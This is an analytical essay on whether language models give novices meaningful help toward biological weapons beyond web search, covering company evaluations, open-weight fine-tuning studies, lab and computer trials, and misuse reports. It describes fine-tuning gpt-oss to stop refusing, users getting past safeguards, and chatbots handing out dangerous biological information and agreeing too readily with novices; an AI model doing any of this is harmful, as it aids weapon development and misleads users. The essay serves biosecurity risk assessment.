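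Anthropic also described a small laboratory pilot from 2024, in which eight people followed basic biology protocols, some with a version of Claude and others with only the internet. The company saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, which it took as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many believe. The pilot was too small and its tasks too easy to establish much. If anything, it weakens Link and LeCun's argument about laboratory skill but supports Chollet, because the people with only the internet also did well. Anthropic was helping to fund a larger trial, whose results came out in 2026.

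Another objection is that precautionary decisions are weak evidence of actual danger. As models improve, a company will find it harder to rule out that a novice could use one to make a weapon, even if no novice could. OpenAI replied that waiting for a biological attack before deciding on safeguards would be unacceptable. Anthropic described the risk as one of low probability and high impact, and wanted to practise using the protections before it needed them. These are good reasons for caution, but the companies did not claim in 2025 to have found that their models were dangerous, so the High and ASL-3 labels do not prove Chollet wrong.

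The companies also evaluate their own models. They choose the tests, set the thresholds and decide what to publish, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind withhold some details as too sensitive. An outside review, *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, pointed out that OpenAI classified ChatGPT Agent as High but not o3, although the two performed similarly on its tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's reasoning about small steps explains the difference, but it also shows how much the classification depended on judgement.

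Deloitte graded the plans in Anthropic's test, SecureBio tested OpenAI's system, and Anthropic gave British and American government institutes access to models before release. These outside checks are better than purely internal testing, although the companies still decided how to use the results. It is also unclear which way the companies' interests would bias them. A High rating brings expensive safeguards, and the filters annoy legitimate users by blocking their questions. But the rating may also advertise a powerful product, or strengthen the case for rules that would burden competitors who publish their models' weights.

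### Open-weight models

The companies' safeguards depended on controlling access, which a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) estimates that open models trail closed ones by six to twelve months. On that estimate, models with the capabilities that worried Anthropic in May 2025 would be available for download by the following spring.

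When OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025, it also studied how dangerous somebody else could make it. Earlier developers had mostly tested whether the version they released would refuse dangerous requests. The OpenAI study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), assumed an adversary with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The researchers retrained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, then trained it further on biology problems with access to a web browser.

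The retraining cut refusals almost to zero without harming the model's general abilities. The retrained model did worse than o3 on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and beat it by one point on the other. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. On SecureBio's tests it scored about the same as o3, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 (an open-weight Chinese model) with browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open models but would not substantially advance them. They had not retrained the rival models in the same way, so they probably overestimated what gpt-oss added.

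This test was far more thorough than the 2023 hackathon with Llama 2, and it provides convincing evidence about what OpenAI set out to measure, which was marginal risk compared with other open-weight models. Chollet, however, was comparing language models with a search engine. A series of releases can move far beyond what Google offers even if each is only slightly more capable than the last. OpenAI had made the same argument a few weeks earlier when it classified ChatGPT Agent as High. The finding that gpt-oss was generally no better than o3 is also less reassuring because OpenAI had described its previous models as on the cusp of the threshold.

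O'Brien and colleagues, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tried instead to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, small by the standards of 2025, on the same general collection of text. Before training some of the models, they removed documents that touched on sensitive biology, about 8% of the total under the strictest filter. They then tested all the models on harmless questions used as a proxy for knowledge relevant to weapons.

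The filtered models knew much less of this material, with no measured loss in their other abilities. On one version of the test, they did no better than chance. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on some 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant scientific text, whereas a few hundred steps can usually undo other protections. OpenAI had cut some of the biology data for gpt-oss by about half and saw no clear effect on its biology scores, so a filter may have to be much more thorough to work.

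The filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when the researchers supplied one, as a model connected to a search tool might. In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues suggested that in such cases "LLMs are likely to offer limited uplift", because a person could use the search tool directly. This is essentially Chollet's argument, and it holds for their experiment, since they had written the questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them from the passage. It is less persuasive for a difficult paper that a beginner could find but not understand, because the model could explain it.

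## Trials with novices and the state of the evidence in 2026

In February 2026 two teams published trials that compared novices who had LLMs with novices who had only the internet. The LLMs made little measurable difference in a laboratory but a large difference on written and programming tasks.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three companies belong, helped fund the study.

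In summer 2025 the participants spent eight weeks working alone in a real laboratory, four hours a day. They attempted five harmless proxy tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to use, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used an LLM.

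The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Four people with LLMs and five without completed them. The percentages below are calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and LLMs | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
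| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The LLM group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference in cell culture was significant (80% against 63%, p = 0.025), but the researchers made several comparisons and did not correct for their number.

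The last row rests on only nine successes, so it is weak evidence for Chollet's claim. Suppose LLMs double a novice's chance of completing the core tasks, from 6% to 12%. A trial of this size would then produce, on average, about five successes without LLMs and nine with them. Luck can easily move each number by two or three, so in about 12% of such trials the LLM group would still do no better than the group without them. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

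The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 19% without LLMs and 40% with them. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The trial is evidence against a percentage-point gain of either size, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from 10 points worse with LLMs to 7 points better. It does not rule out that LLMs doubled a low success rate.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that LLMs make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the effect is positive. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). These results make a modest benefit more likely than none and a tenfold benefit very unlikely.

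People with LLMs also got further before they failed. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they finished the cell culture about six days sooner. The lead at 21 steps is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people took the steps in sequence and an early lead carries over to later steps.

### What held the novices back

More than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells. This takes sterile technique and the ability to tell whether cells look healthy, which people usually learn from a mentor, so beginners should have found it very hard if tacit knowledge were the main barrier.

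Far more people failed at cloning, where the LLMs' shortcomings were largely in the information they gave. They often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Only 12 of the 77 people with LLMs completed the cloning task, so no more than 12 could have completed the core sequence, however much the models helped with the rest. Poor lab skills therefore can't explain the whole result. A later model that got the sequences right might remove this bottleneck, so the trial is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

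Other observations favour the sceptics. Both groups named YouTube as a helpful resource more often than any single LLM, although the votes for chatbots were split among several models. Videos of people doing the procedure are on the open web and may teach manual skills better than text does. Over the eight weeks, participants with LLMs came to see them as less helpful, while those without them grew more convinced that LLMs would have helped.

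Forty per cent of the LLM group never uploaded a picture to a model, and participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Beginners may need more practice with LLMs than the four-hour course they received, or the models may not have been able to help much more.

The researchers also supplied a stocked laboratory and kept the tasks separate. An attacker would have to find the equipment and materials and join the steps together. The trial did not test how much an LLM would help with that.

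### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems. The researchers came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models. Ten participants without a scientific background answered short questions, alternating between access to LLMs and access to only the internet. The other 47 could program, and most did one longer task under one of the two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

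Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to just over 17% with LLMs, a large gain, though the LLM users still got most answers wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe the LLM users as 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure compares the two groups' odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Their accuracy was about three and a half times as high.

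Novices with plenty of time scored 5.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test using the internet alone and 27.7% when they also had LLMs. The second score was above the experts' average of about 22%, though the experts had at most half an hour for each question. This is a direct test of Chollet's comparison, and here he was wrong by a wide margin.

Models working alone often did even better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49% and the novices 25%. Some participants evidently rejected good advice or failed to ask for it. The gap also means that much of the measured uplift came from passing on the model's answer, which is possible on a written test but not at a laboratory bench.

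LLMs failed to help on only one set of problems, a long virology task for which the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. The internet-only group scored 58% and the LLM group 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed most of the work a model would have done. If so, some of the LLM group's advantage on other tasks came from finding the right literature, which is a form of search, though the models did it much better than Google. The virology result is unreliable, however, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

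The sample was small, and some participants had tested LLMs before, so they probably used the models more skilfully than most beginners would.

The two trials conflict less than their headlines suggest. A written question states the problem, but in a laboratory the novice must notice the problem, judge the advice and carry it out. A project also fails if any one step fails, so a model can answer most questions very well without raising the success rate. High scores on written tests, including those that worried the companies in 2025, therefore overstate how much a model helps a novice in practice, though they do show that it contributes knowledge the novice could not find alone.

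### A method that no search would have returned

Some evidence bears on the premise behind Chollet's claim, that an LLM only retrieves what people have written. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an attempt with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to improve a routine method of cloning DNA. GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variations at a time, scientists tried them, and GPT-5 used the best results to plan the next round. After five rounds, and a separate test of ways to get the DNA into bacteria, the improved method produced 79 times as many correct clones as the original from the same amount of DNA.

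Most of that gain came from a simple change in how the scientists handled the bacteria, which gave a 36-fold improvement by itself and resembles a previously published technique. The more original idea was to add two proteins that biologists had already studied but, as far as OpenAI knew, had never used together in a laboratory method. This gave a 2.6-fold improvement, which disappeared when the scientists left out one of the proteins.

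A Google search could not have found this method, because no page described it. Chollet allowed for such results in his 2023 essay on prompting, but not in his claim about bioweapons.

The figure of 79 overstates the result's practical importance. OpenAI does not expect the new protein method to replace the standard one for most purposes, and many of GPT-5's other promising ideas did worse when the scientists repeated them. Trained people did the laboratory work. In a side experiment, a robot followed a cloning protocol written in plain English and showed nearly the same relative improvement as the humans, but it produced only about a tenth as many colonies. Machines may eventually replace some of the manual skill that novices lack.

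### What counts as a search engine

Both teams had to disable part of Google to create an internet-only group. Hong and colleagues used firewalls to block AI-written summaries in search results, and Zhang and colleagues told participants to use the search tab that omits them. Google's summaries come from its Gemini models, so someone who types a question into Google today is often using an LLM. (Chollet's question-answering service of 2014 was an early version of the same idea.)

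This makes his claim hard to test as he put it. If researchers left the summaries on, the gap between Google and a chatbot would shrink, but only because Google had become more like a chatbot. Since he made the claim in 2023, the fair comparison is with search as it mostly worked then, which both trials roughly recreated. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that there is "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between receiving a synthesised answer and finding the pieces yourself.

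Someone deciding whether to release a new model needs a baseline that includes AI search, because the same model could offer large uplift over 2023 search engines but hardly any over those of 2026.

### The companies' judgements in 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it said only that it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold. Its later assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 was more definite. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it calls "CB-1". If the judgement is right, Chollet's claim is false for the strongest models of 2026.

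The harder question for Anthropic is now whether a model can replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon, a level it calls "CB-2". In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of this level, but called the decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, with some uncertainty. By contrast, it thought that its mid-range model, Claude Sonnet 5, would give limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability to make a bioweapon.

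Less is public about how much these models help people in controlled trials. *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, a second-hand summary of the June assessment, mentions a planning exercise in which teams of general biologists using Mythos 5 outperformed teams of specialists. That result would be striking, but the exercise, like those of 2024, took place on paper. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, records that the model saved even experts substantial time and that Anthropic put the risk of catastrophe at "very low but not negligible".

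In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers urged Anthropic to run larger evaluations with human participants, develop new tests with third parties and commission independent risk assessments. As far as they knew, Anthropic had last added an automated CB-2 test in May 2026, before it released Mythos 5. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, it admitted that it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift", Transformer reported.

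OpenAI has moved in the same direction, though less far. In December 2025 it still described GPT-5.2 as on the cusp of being able to help novices cause severe biological harm. By June 2026 it had written in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* that its own evaluations showed advanced models "can meaningfully assist biology workflows", and that it expected this ability to keep spreading. Helping with biology is not the same as helping an attacker, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to stress its models' usefulness because it had just launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for biologists. It also wrote that "biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories and materials, much as the sceptics had said in 2023.

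Experts may gain more from language models than novices do. Transformer reported that in Google's tests of Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the models generally sped up experts but confused beginners by agreeing with them too readily, leaving out details and showing poor strategic judgement. Most of the biosecurity experts it interviewed worried more about trained people than untrained ones. In OpenAI's experiment with GPT-4 two years earlier, biologists with doctorates gained more than students, which hinted at the same pattern. Chollet's comparison with Google search fits trained biologists badly, because they already know how to search the literature and want help with planning, analysis and fixing mistakes.

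### Reported misuse

In August 2026 Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of people around the world had asked chatbots for help related to biological weapons, and that in several cases the models had given detailed instructions. The number shows some demand for such help, but not how many of these people were serious or whether the instructions would have worked.

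*A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, a New York Times story by Dance, is based on chatbot transcripts. It describes conversations that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. All three gave him information that he considered dangerous. Esvelt, who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, wants the companies to withhold much more biological information from the public and share it only with approved users.

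One could object, as Chollet does, that the material was already public. The transcripts alone can't settle this because, like the Llama 2 hackathon, they include no comparison with a search engine. Esvelt is also an expert who knows what to ask and can recognize a good answer. His conversations are good evidence that the safeguards can fail, but much weaker evidence of what a novice would gain.

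The best-documented cases of suspected misuse come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Fox Business counted five biological cases in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, these cases involved scientists who had got around Anthropic's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. One asked Claude to help with a grant application for work on a virus. Anthropic banned the accounts but withheld the scientists' names and countries, partly because it was unsure of their aims.

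These users were researchers, not beginners, and none of the biological cases involved Anthropic's strongest models. Someone who asks Claude for help with a grant application is using it more as a colleague than as a search engine. The cases do not establish that anyone was building a weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that dangerous research and ordinary medicine can look alike, and cites a 2026 American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such programmes already employ specialists, so how much a model helps a novice beyond Google is weak evidence of how much it would help those programmes.

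### Open-weight models

Anthropic could ban those accounts, but a ban cannot stop someone from using a model they have downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that downloadable models lag by six to twelve months, which would mean that the models in both novice trials had downloadable equivalents by about the middle of 2026.

The trials therefore suggest roughly what an open-weight model could give a novice that year: much better answers on paper and perhaps a modest gain in the laboratory. The laboratory result applies especially well to open-weight models because Hong and colleagues had switched the classifiers off. The safeguards on the mid-2025 models may not have made much difference anyway, since about 90% of the LLM users in the trial by Zhang and colleagues gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

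By the same estimate, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos 5 would appear between December 2026 and June 2027. The estimate could be wrong for biology, since a developer may filter the training data or build a model that is weaker in that field. If it holds, anyone will be able to download a model roughly as capable as the one that Anthropic thought could, without its safeguards, significantly help well-resourced attackers.
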